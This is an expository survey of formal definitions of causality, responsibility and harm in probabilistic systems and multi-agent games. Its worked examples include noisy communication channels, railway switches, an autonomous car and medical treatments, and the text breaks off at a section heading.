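A Markov decision process adds choices to a Markov chain. Suppose the controller can send the command either by radio or through an old cable that loses it with probability 0.8. A scheduler is a rule for making such choices, and it may depend on the past or choose at random. Baier and colleagues require a cause to raise the probability of failure under every scheduler that can reach it.

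If the controller always uses the radio, "noisy" passes as before. If it always uses the cable, it never reaches "noisy", so this scheduler doesn't count. Only a scheduler with randomness can show that "noisy" is not a cause. If the controller picks the radio with probability 1/4 and the cable with probability 3/4, the overall probability of failure is 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is more than 0.6, so "noisy" fails the test.

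The requirement is demanding because one bad option elsewhere can disqualify a cause, even if no sensible controller would take that option. Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022) acknowledge in the extended version of the work, *Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes*, that the requirement often leaves an effect without any cause. They suggest considering only schedulers that follow a given pattern, which could come from log files after a failure.

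### Checking and finding causes

To check whether a single state c is a cause, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes w, the lowest probability of failure from c under any scheduler.
2. It changes the model so that c leads directly to failure with probability w and otherwise to a safe end.
3. It computes q, the highest probability of failure from the start of the changed model.
4. If q < w, c is a cause. If q > w, it is not. If they are equal, c is a cause exactly when the choices that achieve q never lead to c.

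For "noisy", w is 0.6. With the cable above, q is 0.8, so the result is "no". With a cable that loses the command with probability 0.5, q is 0.5 and the result is "yes". If q is exactly 0.6, the result is also "yes", because only the cable achieves q, and the cable bypasses the radio.

This check takes polynomial time. It also shows whether an effect has any cause, because in every global cause, the state with the highest w is a strict cause by itself.

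Checking a global cause is harder. One can rewrite the condition as

Pr(C) × Pr(failure without C) < (1 − Pr(C)) × Pr(C, then failure).

For {noisy, busy} and the radio alone, this is 0.5 × 0.01 < 0.5 × 0.15. In a decision process, all these probabilities depend on the scheduler, so finding a scheduler that violates the condition means solving quadratic constraints. The conference paper showed that the check can be done in polynomial memory, and the extended version improved this bound to coNP. Baier and colleagues suspect that the problem is hard but have not proved it.

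| Task | Strict causes | Global causes |
|---|---|---|
| Check a given set | polynomial time | coNP; polynomial time for Markov chains |
| Decide whether a cause exists | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Find the cause with the best recall or coverage ratio | polynomial time | polynomial space; NP-hard to decide whether a cause reaches a given value |
| Find the cause with the best f-score | polynomial space; polynomial time for Markov chains | polynomial space; NP-hard to decide whether a cause reaches a given value |

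These results apply when the failure is reaching certain states. If the failure is a property of infinite runs, such as "the pump stops only finitely often", checking a strict cause is also in coNP.

### How well a cause predicts the failure

The measures in the table come from statistics, where they rate tests with a positive or negative result. Here, the test is positive if the run reaches the cause. Let TP be the probability that the cause and the failure both occur, FP the probability of the cause without the failure, and FN the probability of the failure without the cause.

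- **Precision** is TP / (TP + FP), the share of positive runs that fail.
- **Recall** is TP / (TP + FN), the share of failures that the cause precedes.
- The **coverage ratio** is TP / FN.
- The **f-score** is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

For the radio alone, the two causes compare as follows.

| Cause | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | Coverage ratio | f-score |
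|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {noisy} | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.67 |
| {noisy, busy} | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 15 | 0.45 |

The larger set precedes nearly all failures, but 70% of its alarms are false. {noisy} has the higher f-score, although an engineer might still prefer the larger set if a lost command is dangerous and a false alarm does little harm.

In a decision process, each measure takes its worst value over all schedulers, so a state can meet the definition of a cause and still be useless as a warning. With the cable that loses half of all commands, for example, {noisy} is a strict cause, but its recall, coverage ratio and f-score are all 0 because the controller might always use the cable.

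A related notion, the p-cause, is designed for monitoring. The probability of failure after each warning must be at least p, and a warning must precede practically every failure. For p = 0.1, "noisy", "busy" and the loss of a command on a clear channel together form a p-cause. The last of these is itself a failure. The definition allows this, so a p-cause always exists but may give no advance notice.

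In their survey, Baier and colleagues call a formal account of why a system behaves as it does an explication. Counterexamples, causes and degrees of responsibility can all serve as explications. An explication can be backward-looking, like an actual cause, which accounts for an effect that has occurred, or forward-looking, like a probability-raising cause, which concerns what may happen. Probability-raising causes can help a designer decide which states to monitor or avoid, but they don't explain why a particular command got lost.

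### Why raising the probability is not enough

Probability-raising is symmetric. A noisy channel raises the probability of a loss from 0.16 to 0.6, and a loss raises the probability that the channel was noisy from 0.2 to 0.75. The definitions therefore also require the cause to come before the effect. This requirement doesn't exclude an earlier event that merely shares a cause with the effect. Suppose a warning lamp switches on just before the controller sends the command if and only if the channel is noisy. The probability of a loss is 0.6 when the lamp is on, so "lamp on" is a strict cause, even though unplugging the lamp would not prevent any losses.

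The opposite problem is that a cause can make its effect less likely. Suppose the controller can switch to a backup transmitter when the channel is noisy, and switching reduces the probability of losing a command from 0.6 to 0.2. In one run, the controller switches and the backup loses the command. The switch was part of how this command was lost, even though it made a loss less likely.

In 2017, the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn proposed a probabilistic extension of the Halpern–Pearl definition that handles both cases. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) summarises it. The definition replaces conditional probabilities with interventions and keeps the contingency W. C = c is a cause of an effect if, with W held at its actual values, setting C to c makes the effect more likely than setting C to some alternative c′. This must still be true when,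 in the scenario with c, any of the variables between cause and effect are also held at their actual values.

The lamp fails this test because switching it on or off by intervention doesn't affect the channel, so the probability of a loss is the same either way. The switch to the backup passes, with the noise and the main transmitter in W. In the actual run, the controller didn't use the main transmitter, so that transmitter did not lose the command.

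| Held at actual values | Loss if the controller switches | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| noise | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| noise, main transmitter | 0.2 | 0 |
| noise, main transmitter, and the backup's fault if the controller switches | 1 | 0 |

This result concerns one run. Switching is still the better policy, and removing the backup because it "caused" a loss would make the system worse.

The explicit alternative c′ also helps when a command is lost on a busy channel. The channel's being busy rather than clear is a cause of the loss, because the probability of loss is 0.1 on a busy channel and 0.02 on a clear one.

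Halpern instead suggests moving all randomness into the exogenous variables, so that each context is deterministic and the ordinary definition applies. This gives the same result for the backup, because the contingency keeps the main transmitter from losing the command. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* reports that Fang revised Fenton-Glynn's version in 2022 to correct its results in cases such as voting and overdetermination, where several sufficient causes occur together. Fang's revision takes into account what actually happened in the run instead of computing the probabilities afresh after the intervention.

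### Finding such causes with a solver

*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) adapts Fenton-Glynn's definition to Markov chains without cycles and uses the solver Z3 to search for causes. It uses his definition rather than Halpern's approach because a controller's own actions can be noisy. The method compares a tree of possible runs for the actual world with one for the counterfactual world. The variables in W must take the same sequence of values in both trees, apart from repetitions.

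Their worked example is a small model of Mountain Car, in which noise sends the car to one of two states with equal probability. The car later fails with probability 0.69 from the first state and 0.3 from the second. They identify the first state as the cause because the probability of reaching it and then failing is 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.345, compared with 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the second.

This comparison tests whether the cause precedes more than half of all failures, which means a coverage ratio above 1. It doesn't test whether the state raises the probability of failure, although in this example it does. The printed formula and the solver's constraints are weaker still, because they replace 0.345 with 0.5, the probability of reaching a cause state from which failure is possible. In the radio example, if both trees start from the beginning and nothing is held fixed, even the clear channel would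 pass this weaker test, with 0.5 against 0.15. An engineer should therefore check the solver's results against Fenton-Glynn's definition before calling them actual causes.

To save time, the method merges similar states and splits them again if it finds no cause, much as Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour's earlier method did. A merged state no longer has a single set of probabilities, so the chain becomes a Markov decision process. The solver compares the lowest failure probability in the actual world with the highest in the counterfactual one. The method splits either the state with the most actions or the one with the widest range of failure probabilities. The table gives average times over ten runs for the largest model in each case study.

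| Case study | States | Without merging (s) | With merging, faster of the two rules (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 27,547 | 18 | 1.2 |
| Lunar Lander | 47,915 | 39 | 9.9 |
| F-16, reaching a target speed | 13,842 | 9,582 | 396 |
| F-16, reaching a target altitude | 6,535 | 7,464 | 320 |

The F-16 models took longer despite having fewer states, because their runs are longer and branch less. Merging doesn't always save time. On a Lunar Lander model with 5,670 states, the computation took 19 seconds with one of the splitting rules and 7 seconds without merging.

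The simulators are deterministic, so Rafieioskouei and colleagues added noise with randomly generated probabilities. The case studies therefore test the speed of the search but can't show how likely the failures are in practice.

In one F-16 run, the aircraft was supposed to climb from 1,000 to 1,400 feet. The method identified the cause as a state at 1,293 feet from which the aircraft was certain to violate its G-force limit. Rafieioskouei and colleagues explain that the aircraft had climbed so quickly that the autopilot corrected abruptly. That explanation is useful, but it comes from their reading of the simulation, while the method reported only the state in which failure had become unavoidable.

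### Which logics can express these causes

PCTL, a probabilistic version of the branching-time logic CTL, can express that the probability of an event is above or below a fixed number. Samantha Kleinberg used it to define causes in Markov chains, with a threshold that separates the probability of the effect after the cause from its probability at the start. For the noisy channel, the threshold could be 0.2, because the probability of a loss is at least 0.2 from "noisy" and below 0.2 from the start. For a given Markov chain, this definition captures strict causes, except for the condition that excludes redundant states. But if the probabilities change, the engineer may need a new threshold.

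Unlike PCTL, HyperPCTL can compare two probabilities directly, because it quantifies over several states and refers to the probability of what happens from each. It can therefore express strict causes in a Markov chain without a threshold, and Rafieioskouei and colleagues use it for their version of Fenton-Glynn's definition. PCTL's basic operators can't express global causes even with a threshold, because these causes involve a conditional probability.

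PCTL is also limited for Markov decision processes because each of its probability bounds covers all schedulers separately, whereas the definition of a probability-raising cause compares two probabilities under the same scheduler. In 2020, Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah introduced PHL, a logic that can refer to particular schedulers. It can express that a failure is more likely if a certain action is taken than if it is not. Checks of a controller against a default policy use the same kind of comparison between policies.

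Baier and colleagues show that one can also answer this question with their own definition, provided the system cannot return to the state where it makes the choice. One builds a model that enters one of two copies of the system with equal probability. The first copy allows only the action at that state, and the second allows only its alternatives. With the cable that loses half of all commands, the probability of a loss is 0.5 in the copy with the cable and (0.5 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.33 overall, so choosing the cable raises the probability of a loss.

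## Dividing responsibility among agents in a game

A Markov decision process has a single controller, but many systems have several components or people who make choices independently. When such a system fails, some of them may have been able to prevent the failure alone, and others only by acting together. Game theory offers ways to divide the responsibility among them.

The example in this section simplifies one from *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024). A train approaches a station where one platform is closed for maintenance. Alice controls the first switch and can send the train straight to the open platform. On the other branch, the train passes Bob's switch and then Charlie's, and it reaches the open platform only if both are set correctly. Alice alone can therefore keep the train off the closed platform, and so can Bob and Charlie together.

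### Games, strategies and coalitions

A concurrent game structure is a state graph for several agents. In each state, all agents choose an action at the same time, and their combined actions determine the next state. A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's next action for every possible history. A coalition is a group of agents who coordinate their strategies. It can *enforce* an outcome if it has strategies that lead to the outcome whatever the other agents do.

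Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie set their switches at the same moment, each to "safe" or "unsafe". The game then has one move with eight joint choices. Three of these lead to the closed platform, namely those where Alice and at least one of the others choose "unsafe".

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, represent games as trees in which the agents choose one after another. To model simultaneous choices, they let one agent choose first and mark the resulting states as indistinguishable to the next agent. They define three kinds of responsibility for an event, which here is the train's arrival at the closed platform:

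- **Forward:** the coalition can prevent the event from the start of the game.
- **Strategic backward:** at some point in the observed run, the coalition could still have enforced a different outcome, using only what its members knew.
- **Causal backward:** the coalition could have avoided the event if all other agents had kept their actual strategies.

In each case, a coalition is responsible only if no smaller part of it has the same power. The forward responsible coalitions are {Alice} and {Bob, Charlie}. Causal responsibility depends on the run. If Charlie's switch was safe and Alice's and Bob's were not, Bob could have avoided the failure without Charlie changing anything, so the causally responsible coalitions are {Alice} and {Bob}.

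Baier, Funke and Majumdar also prove that, if agents remember what they have seen and done, a coalition is forward responsible exactly when it contains a strategically backward responsible coalition for every run in which the event occurs, and no smaller coalition does. An analysis at design time therefore identifies the groups that will have had a chance to prevent the failure, however it happens.

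### Shapley shares and degrees of responsibility

The Shapley value uses these coalitions to assign each agent a share of responsibility. Agents join a coalition one at a time, and the credit goes to the agent whose arrival first enables the coalition to prevent the failure. An agent's share is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which that agent gets the credit.

| Order of joining | Who gets the credit |
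|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Alice |
| Alice, Charlie, Bob | Alice |
| Bob, Alice, Charlie | Alice |
| Bob, Charlie, Alice | Charlie |
| Charlie, Alice, Bob | Alice |
| Charlie, Bob, Alice | Bob |

Alice gets the credit in four of the six orders, so her share is 2/3, and Bob and Charlie have 1/6 each. The degree of responsibility is instead 1/(1+k), where k is the number of other agents an agent needs. Alice needs none, so her degree is 1. Bob and Charlie each need one, so theirs is 1/2.

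The measures differ partly because the shares add up to 1, whereas each agent's degree depends only on the smallest coalition that the agent needs. If six agents could each have prevented a failure alone, each would have Bob's share of 1/6 but a degree of 1. Shares can therefore be used to compare agents only within the same game.

The degree also ignores how many coalitions an agent can complete. Suppose agent 3 could have prevented a failure together with either agent 1 or agent 2, and no other pair could have. All three have a degree of 1/2, but agent 3 has a Shapley value of 2/3 and the others have 1/6 each. The degree seems more useful for finding single points of failure, while the Shapley value is better suited to dividing a cost or deciding which component to examine first.

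The causal shares for the three failing runs of the train example are as follows.

| Unsafe switches | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Alice's and Bob's | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Alice's and Charlie's | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The strategic shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 in all three runs, because nobody knew the others' settings when choosing. Charlie therefore has a strategic share even when his own switch was safe. The same happens in a secret ballot with n voters, where each voter has a strategic share of 1/n in the result, including those who voted against it. If the vote was 7 to 4, only the seven winning voters have a causal share, which is 1/7 each. (The paper gives 1/4, but seven such shares would add up to more than 1.)

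### What the agents know

An agent may be able to prevent a failure without knowing how. In another example from Baier and colleagues, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, but nobody knows who. They can be sure of saving the prisoner only if all ten hold their fire, so each has a forward share and a strategic share of 1/10. The marksman with the live bullet has a causal share of 1.

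In 2019, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues defined forward and backward responsibility for agents with imperfect information, using concurrent game structures that record which states each agent can't tell apart. Baier and colleagues object that the 2019 definition of backward responsibility does not fully account for this ignorance. The definition requires an alternative strategy to work from one state on the run, but not from the other states the agent could have been in for all it knew.

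Suppose two players each choose a side of a coin without seeing the other's choice, and the event is that the sides differ. If the model lists player 1's choice before player 2's, only player 2 is responsible under the 2019 definition, although both acted on the same information. This is a good reason to model simultaneous choices as a single step, which should remove the problem because there is then no state between the choices.

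Under the 2019 definition, checking whether a coalition is backward responsible is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, which is harder than NP unless the two classes coincide. All three of Baier, Funke and Majumdar's notions can be checked in polynomial time, but the input is a tree that lists every possible run, which can be exponentially larger than a state graph for the same game.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues also used Shapley values, but in games without random events. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns responsibility to individual players when outcomes are partly random.

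### The importance of a state

The players can also be the states of a system. Mascle, Baier and colleagues (2021), in *Responsibility and verification*, study systems in which a state may have several possible successors. They ask whether a given set of states can enforce an LTL specification by choosing their successors, whatever successors the other states choose. The importance value of a state is its Shapley value in this game.

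One example is a system that repeatedly tests a server. After a correct response, the system enters the state "ok", where it may wait before the next test. The specification requires infinitely many tests and only finitely many incorrect responses. It holds only if "ok" and the server both make choices that help satisfy it, so each has an importance of 1/2.

If the engineer adds a backup server, the state "check" has to choose which server to test. The specification now requires good choices by "ok" and by any two of "check", the server and the backup. If both servers work, it doesn't matter which one "check" selects, and if only one works, "check" can select that one. The importance of "ok" is still 1/2, and the other three states have 1/6 each. A degree based on the smallest sufficient set would be 1/3 for all four states, so it would not show that "ok" is more important.

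This method varies only the system's choices and leaves the system itself unchanged, whereas coverage checks alter its labels. In a deterministic system every state would have an importance of 0, so a possible fault must be modeled as a choice.

How hard responsibility is to compute depends on the specification. For "infinitely often p", checking whether a set of states can enforce it takes polynomial time. But deciding whether a state has any importance is NP-complete, and computing its importance is #P-complete, which is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. For LTL in general, solving the game for even a single set of states takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

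### Responsibility for one counterexample

The importance value is a forward measure. To find which states were responsible for a particular counterexample, one can *engrave* the observed run into the system. This means that states on the run must repeat the choice they made if they are outside the coalition, while those in the coalition may choose freely. The optimistic version assumes that states off the run help satisfy the requirement, and the pessimistic version assumes that they work against it.

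*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) extends this method from safety to other temporal requirements. In the pessimistic version, deciding whether a state has a positive share is NP-complete, and computing the share is #P-complete. The optimistic version takes polynomial time for safety and reachability, because every responsible state could have prevented the violation alone and all of them have equal shares. For "infinitely often p", identifying the responsible states still takes polynomial time, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for computing their shares.

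The number of coalitions doubles with each added player, so trying them all is feasible only for up to about 30 players. A refinement algorithm therefore starts with large groups of states and treats each group as one player. It splits the groups that have a positive share and recomputes the shares, repeating this until every group with a positive share is a single state. It has to recompute because grouping changes the shares. If Alice and Charlie acted as one agent, that agent could always prevent the failure, and Bob's share would fall from 1/6 to 0.

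The algorithm is part of the tool SVaBResp, which reads models in the language of the model checker PRISM, provided they contain no probabilities. The table shows average times over ten runs.

| Model | States | Players | Players with a positive share | Without refinement (s) | With refinement (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining philosophers | 36 | 22 | 22 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Railway station | 84 | 27 | 24 | 25.9 | 7.7 |
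| Generals | 60 | 38 | 20 | over 60 | 1.0 |
| Medical lab | 1,715,201 | 53 | 2 | over 60 | 23.1 |
| Artificial "clouds" | 999,002 | 332,999 | 1 | over 60 | 1.7 |

Refinement helps most when few players matter. Some artificial models still exceeded the limit of 60 seconds under most rules for splitting the groups.

In the medical lab, ten centrifuges test samples, and the model checker found that the lab could report too many clean samples. With the system's modules and shared actions as players, the tool assigned half the responsibility to centrifuge 5 and half to the scheduler, which could have avoided sending samples to that centrifuge. The code for centrifuge 5 used ≤ instead of = when checking whether three minutes had passed, so a test could end too early. The result is convincing for a model with hundreds of lines of code, although it concerns a single error.

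The shares can also mislead. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann analysed a protocol that resends lost messages. As in the train example, the shares were 2/3 for one state, the sender's "waiting for acknowledgement", and 1/6 for each of two others. But the sender has no choices while it waits. A second analysis, which also distinguished the states of the communication channel, assigned the responsibility to the start of transmission, where the channel can lose a message.

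In a model of the dining philosophers, the scheduler at first had all the responsibility because it selected both the philosopher and the fork. When the model was changed so that each philosopher chose a fork before taking it, half of the responsibility moved to the modules. An engineer should therefore check which part of the model makes each choice before relying on the shares.

### Why one trace is not enough

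A trace records what the agents did, but each agent's share of responsibility also depends on who controlled each choice, what each agent knew and how the others would have responded to a change. In an example from Baier and colleagues, four bystanders arrive one after another at an accident with three victims, and each can help one victim. Only bystander 1 helps, and the event in question is that at least one victim dies.

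| What the others would have done | Causal shares of bystanders 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Nobody else would have helped in any case | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Bystander 4 would have helped if bystander 3 had | 0, 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

Both rows have the same observed trace. In the second row, bystander 3 could have saved everybody by setting an example alone, while bystanders 2 and 4 could have done so only together.

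### Ability to prevent and causation

One objection to these methods is that being able to prevent a failure is different from causing it. In an example from *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, a fitter installs normal glass instead of rock-proof glass, and Ada breaks the window with a rock. Julia could also throw a rock but does not. Pessimistic backward responsibility gives the fitter 2/3 and Ada and Julia 1/6 each, because Julia might have thrown if Ada had not. Julia therefore has the same share as Ada even though she did nothing. Causal backward responsibility avoids this if the model specifies that Julia would not have thrown. The fitter and Ada then have 1/2 each.

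Causal backward responsibility gives Suzy and Billy a share of 1/2 each because neither could have saved the bottle alone, even though only Suzy's rock hit it. Baier, Funke and Majumdar prove that in a game translated from a causal model, causal backward responsibility coincides with the but-for test, which can't distinguish Suzy from Billy.

The Halpern–Pearl definition singles out Suzy as the cause by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. The argument for holding Billy responsible too is that nobody decided his rock would miss. By the same argument, if two assassins shot a person at the same time, we would hold both responsible even if physics determined whose bullet arrived first.

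The two accounts also disagree about a case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the man survives. All versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition count the antidote as a cause of his survival. In the game, however, the bodyguard has no causal responsibility for it, because the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote.

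The defence is persuasive for moral or legal responsibility, where the agents' choices matter most, but less so for debugging. An engineer who needs to know which of two redundant controllers sent the command that opened a valve would learn from the game only that each controller bears half the responsibility.

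## When an action counts as harm: the car that hits the safety fence

Responsibility calculations start from an outcome already classed as a failure. Whether an action *harmed* a person also depends on how good the outcome was for that person and on the alternative it is compared with.

Beckers and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It is designed to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, but the collision is only 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob. His injuries would have been much worse if the car had done nothing. Bob claims the car harmed him, and that he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt if the car had alerted him.

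### A default utility and a better alternative

Beckers and colleagues add two things to a structural causal model: a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a *default utility*, below which an outcome can count as harm. An action x harms a person in a given model and context if two conditions hold:

- **H1.** The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
- **H2.** There is an alternative x′ such that x *rather than* x′ caused the actual outcome *rather than* some better one.

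"Caused" has the sense of the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, which allows contingencies. *Strict harm* adds a third condition on the same alternative:

- **H3.** Without any contingency, x′ would have led to an outcome at least as good as the actual one.

H1 separates harm from a failure to benefit. If Batman keeps golf clubs that he might have given to Robin, H2 holds because Robin would have been better off with them. But Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so the default is to have none, and H1 fails. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be to receive them, and Batman would have harmed him by keeping them.

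In the model of the car, C = 1 means that there is a stationary car, and F = 1 means that the autonomous car steers into the fence. The other equations are:

- FH (hits the fence) = F
- CH (hits the stationary car) = C and not FH
- O (outcome for Bob) = 0.5 if FH = 1, 0 if CH = 1, and 1 otherwise

The utility of each outcome is the value of O.

| | F | FH | CH | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
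| F ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F ← 0, CH ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the default is that Bob is unhurt, with utility 1. The third row satisfies H2, so the car harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because the second row shows that doing nothing would have been worse. Bob's complaint adds a third action to the model, alerting him. If he is right about his driving, the alert would have led to an outcome with utility 1, so the car strictly harmed him.

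A lower default is also defensible. Beckers and colleagues discuss a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out, and suggest that surviving might be all that matters to her. By the same reasoning, Bob's default could be the utility of the collision he was heading for, which is 0.

| Default | Alternatives to the fence | Harm? | Strict harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| unhurt (1) | do nothing | yes | no |
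| unhurt (1) | do nothing; alert Bob, who avoids the obstacle | yes | yes |
| unhurt (1) | do nothing; alert Bob, who reacts too late | yes | no |
| collision (0) | any | no | no |

The definition narrows the dispute to what Bob was entitled to expect and what else the car could have done, but does not resolve it.

The "yes" in the first row is open to doubt because it relies on a contingency in which the car stays in its lane without hitting the obstacle, and none of the car's available actions leads to that outcome. The philosophers Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg deny that there is harm in an essentially identical case. Beckers and colleagues reply that the manufacturer can admit the harm and still justify it, since doing nothing would have caused strict harm. Strict harm seems the more useful test for a complaint against the manufacturer.

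### How much harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the definition into a number. If the actual outcome has utility u, the better one has utility u′ and the default is d, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u),

with the largest value over all alternatives and better outcomes that satisfy the causal condition. For the car with default 1, this gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The minimum ensures that nobody is blamed for missing a default that was out of reach. If the customary tip is $20 but a diner has only $5 and leaves $1, the harm to the waiter is the missing $4, not $19.

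The default can decide which action is less harmful. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable at utility 0.5, while surgery cures the patient with probability 0.9 and is otherwise fatal. With full health as the default, the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the drug and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for surgery. If the patient has grown used to the drug and 0.5 is the default, the drug does no harm and surgery still has an expected harm of 0.05. (The paper gives 0.5 and 0.1 for the first case, which ignores its own rule that harm can't exceed what the alternative would have gained.)

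### Loss relative to a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default *action* in place of a default utility. For an observed action and outcome y, the harm is the sum, over all outcomes y′, of

Pr(the default action would have led to y′, given what was observed) × max(0, U(y′) − U(y)).

One first uses the observation to update the probabilities of the hidden factors, then replaces the action with the default while keeping those factors the same. The benefit is the same sum as the harm, but with the two utilities swapped. If the car's default action is to do nothing, Bob's harm is 0 and his benefit is 0.5.

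Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The model gives each patient three independent traits:

- half of patients are *robust* and recover without treatment;
- 40% are *resistant* to treatment 1, so they recover with it only if they are robust;
- 20% are *allergic* to treatment 2, which kills them and cures everybody else.

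Under treatment 1, only patients who are resistant and not robust die, and they make up 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of all patients. Treatment 2 also has a death rate of 20%. But half of those who die under treatment 2 would have recovered without treatment, while nobody who dies under treatment 1 would have.

| Share of patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80% | 80% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |
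| Recover, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |

Benefit minus harm is 30 percentage points for both treatments, which is also the improvement in the recovery rate. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, the gain in expected utility over the default action equals expected benefit minus expected harm. A doctor who only maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the treatments. To express a preference for treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ > 0 measures aversion to harm.

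A trial that recorded only recoveries could not reveal the difference. Either treatment's harm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on whether the patients the treatment killed would have recovered anyway. Determining the rate requires a model of how each patient would have responded to the other option. Richens and colleagues also prove that objectives that depend only on the context, the action and the outcome can fail when the way actions lead to outcomes changes. Under mild assumptions about the user's preferences, for every such objective there is some change after which maximising it can select a needlessly harmful action, even with retraining.

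Beckers and colleagues calculate different figures for the same treatments because they take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 2 harms all 20% who die from it, including those the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 80% of the patients who die under it would have survived under treatment 2.

They object that with "no treatment" as the default action, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. That would be a serious problem for a hospital that only minimised harm. But Richens and colleagues weigh harm against utility, and by their formula treatment 2 is still better than no treatment unless λ is greater than 3. Richens and colleagues object in turn to the 16%. Medical studies usually compare a drug with a placebo, and a drug that helps some patients less than another would is normally called less effective, not harmful.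 The 16% is sensible if a doctor could have known which treatment each patient needed.

### The drone and the refugees

In another case from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp. A refugee camp and a rebel camp are close together, and the rebels are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees. If it had not, the rebels would have killed them.

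This example has the same structure as the bottle story. Let B = 1 if the drone bombs the camp, and R = 1 if the rebels are ready to attack. The bomb kills the refugees if B = 1, and the rebels kill them if R = 1 and the bomb has not already done so.

| | Killed by the bomb | Killed by the rebels | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | no | yes |
| No bombing | no | yes | yes |
| No bombing, and the rebels' killing held at "no" | no | no | no |

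The refugees lost nothing compared with inaction, so the counterfactual harm is 0. Under the causal definition with survival as the default, the third row shows that the drone harmed them. The harm is also strict, because the outcome without the bombing would have been no worse.

"Do no worse than inaction" and "cause no harm" are therefore different requirements. The drone meets the first but violates the second, and the reverse is also possible. Richens and colleagues mention a thief who steals half of somebody's lottery winnings. The victim is worse off than if the thief had done nothing, but if the default utility is that of an ordinary life without a jackpot, H1 fails and the theft doesn't count as harm. Avoiding this result requires raising the default as soon as the person wins.

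The requirements also need different models. Checking the first requires the run that the default action would have produced under the same circumstances. Checking the second can require a contingency that may not match any run of the system, such as one where rebels are ready to attack but do not.

Richens and colleagues can obtain the causal result for the drone with a *path-specific* version of their definition. This version replaces the action with the default but blocks its influence along chosen paths, in this case the path from the bombing to the rebels' attack. For the car, blocking the path from the fence to the collision gives a harm of 0.5, while the unrestricted harm is 0. These values match harm and strict harm, respectively.

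Beckers and colleagues object that a free choice of paths lets the modeller tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that the choice is part of the question. In one of their examples, a thief takes $1 from Bob before another thief can take $2. In the other, a bystander shoots Bob painlessly before a captor can torture him to death. The equations are the same, but most people would say that the first thief harmed Bob and the bystander did not. This defence is reasonable for explaining judgements after the event, but for a specification, somebody would have to fix the paths in advance.

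### The drowning soldier

Considering contingencies can also lead to attributing harm where there seems to be none. Richens and colleagues give a case against the causal definition in which a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to save him, and a second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

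| | Rescue attempt | First shoots | Second shoots | Soldier dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | no | no | yes | yes |
| Attempt ← yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Attempt ← yes, first sharpshooter held at "no" | yes | no | no | no |

The counterfactual harm relative to a rescue attempt is 0, because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But the third row makes the officer's decision a cause of the death, so the decision counts as harm under any default that also makes the second sharpshooter's shot harmful.

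In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues concede that actual causation is "not yet a fully solved problem". They give a simpler case in which an officer must decide whether to order two soldiers to shoot a man, and one soldier is a spy who will do the opposite of what he hears. The man dies either way. It sounds right to say that the officer caused the death if he gave the order, but much less so if he didn't, although the two situations have the same structure. They note that one could appeal to the different norms for ordering a killing and not ordering it, but set the problem aside because it concerns causation in general. Norms might not help with the drowning soldier, however, because that officer had a duty to attempt a rescue if he could.

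### Harm as a safety specification

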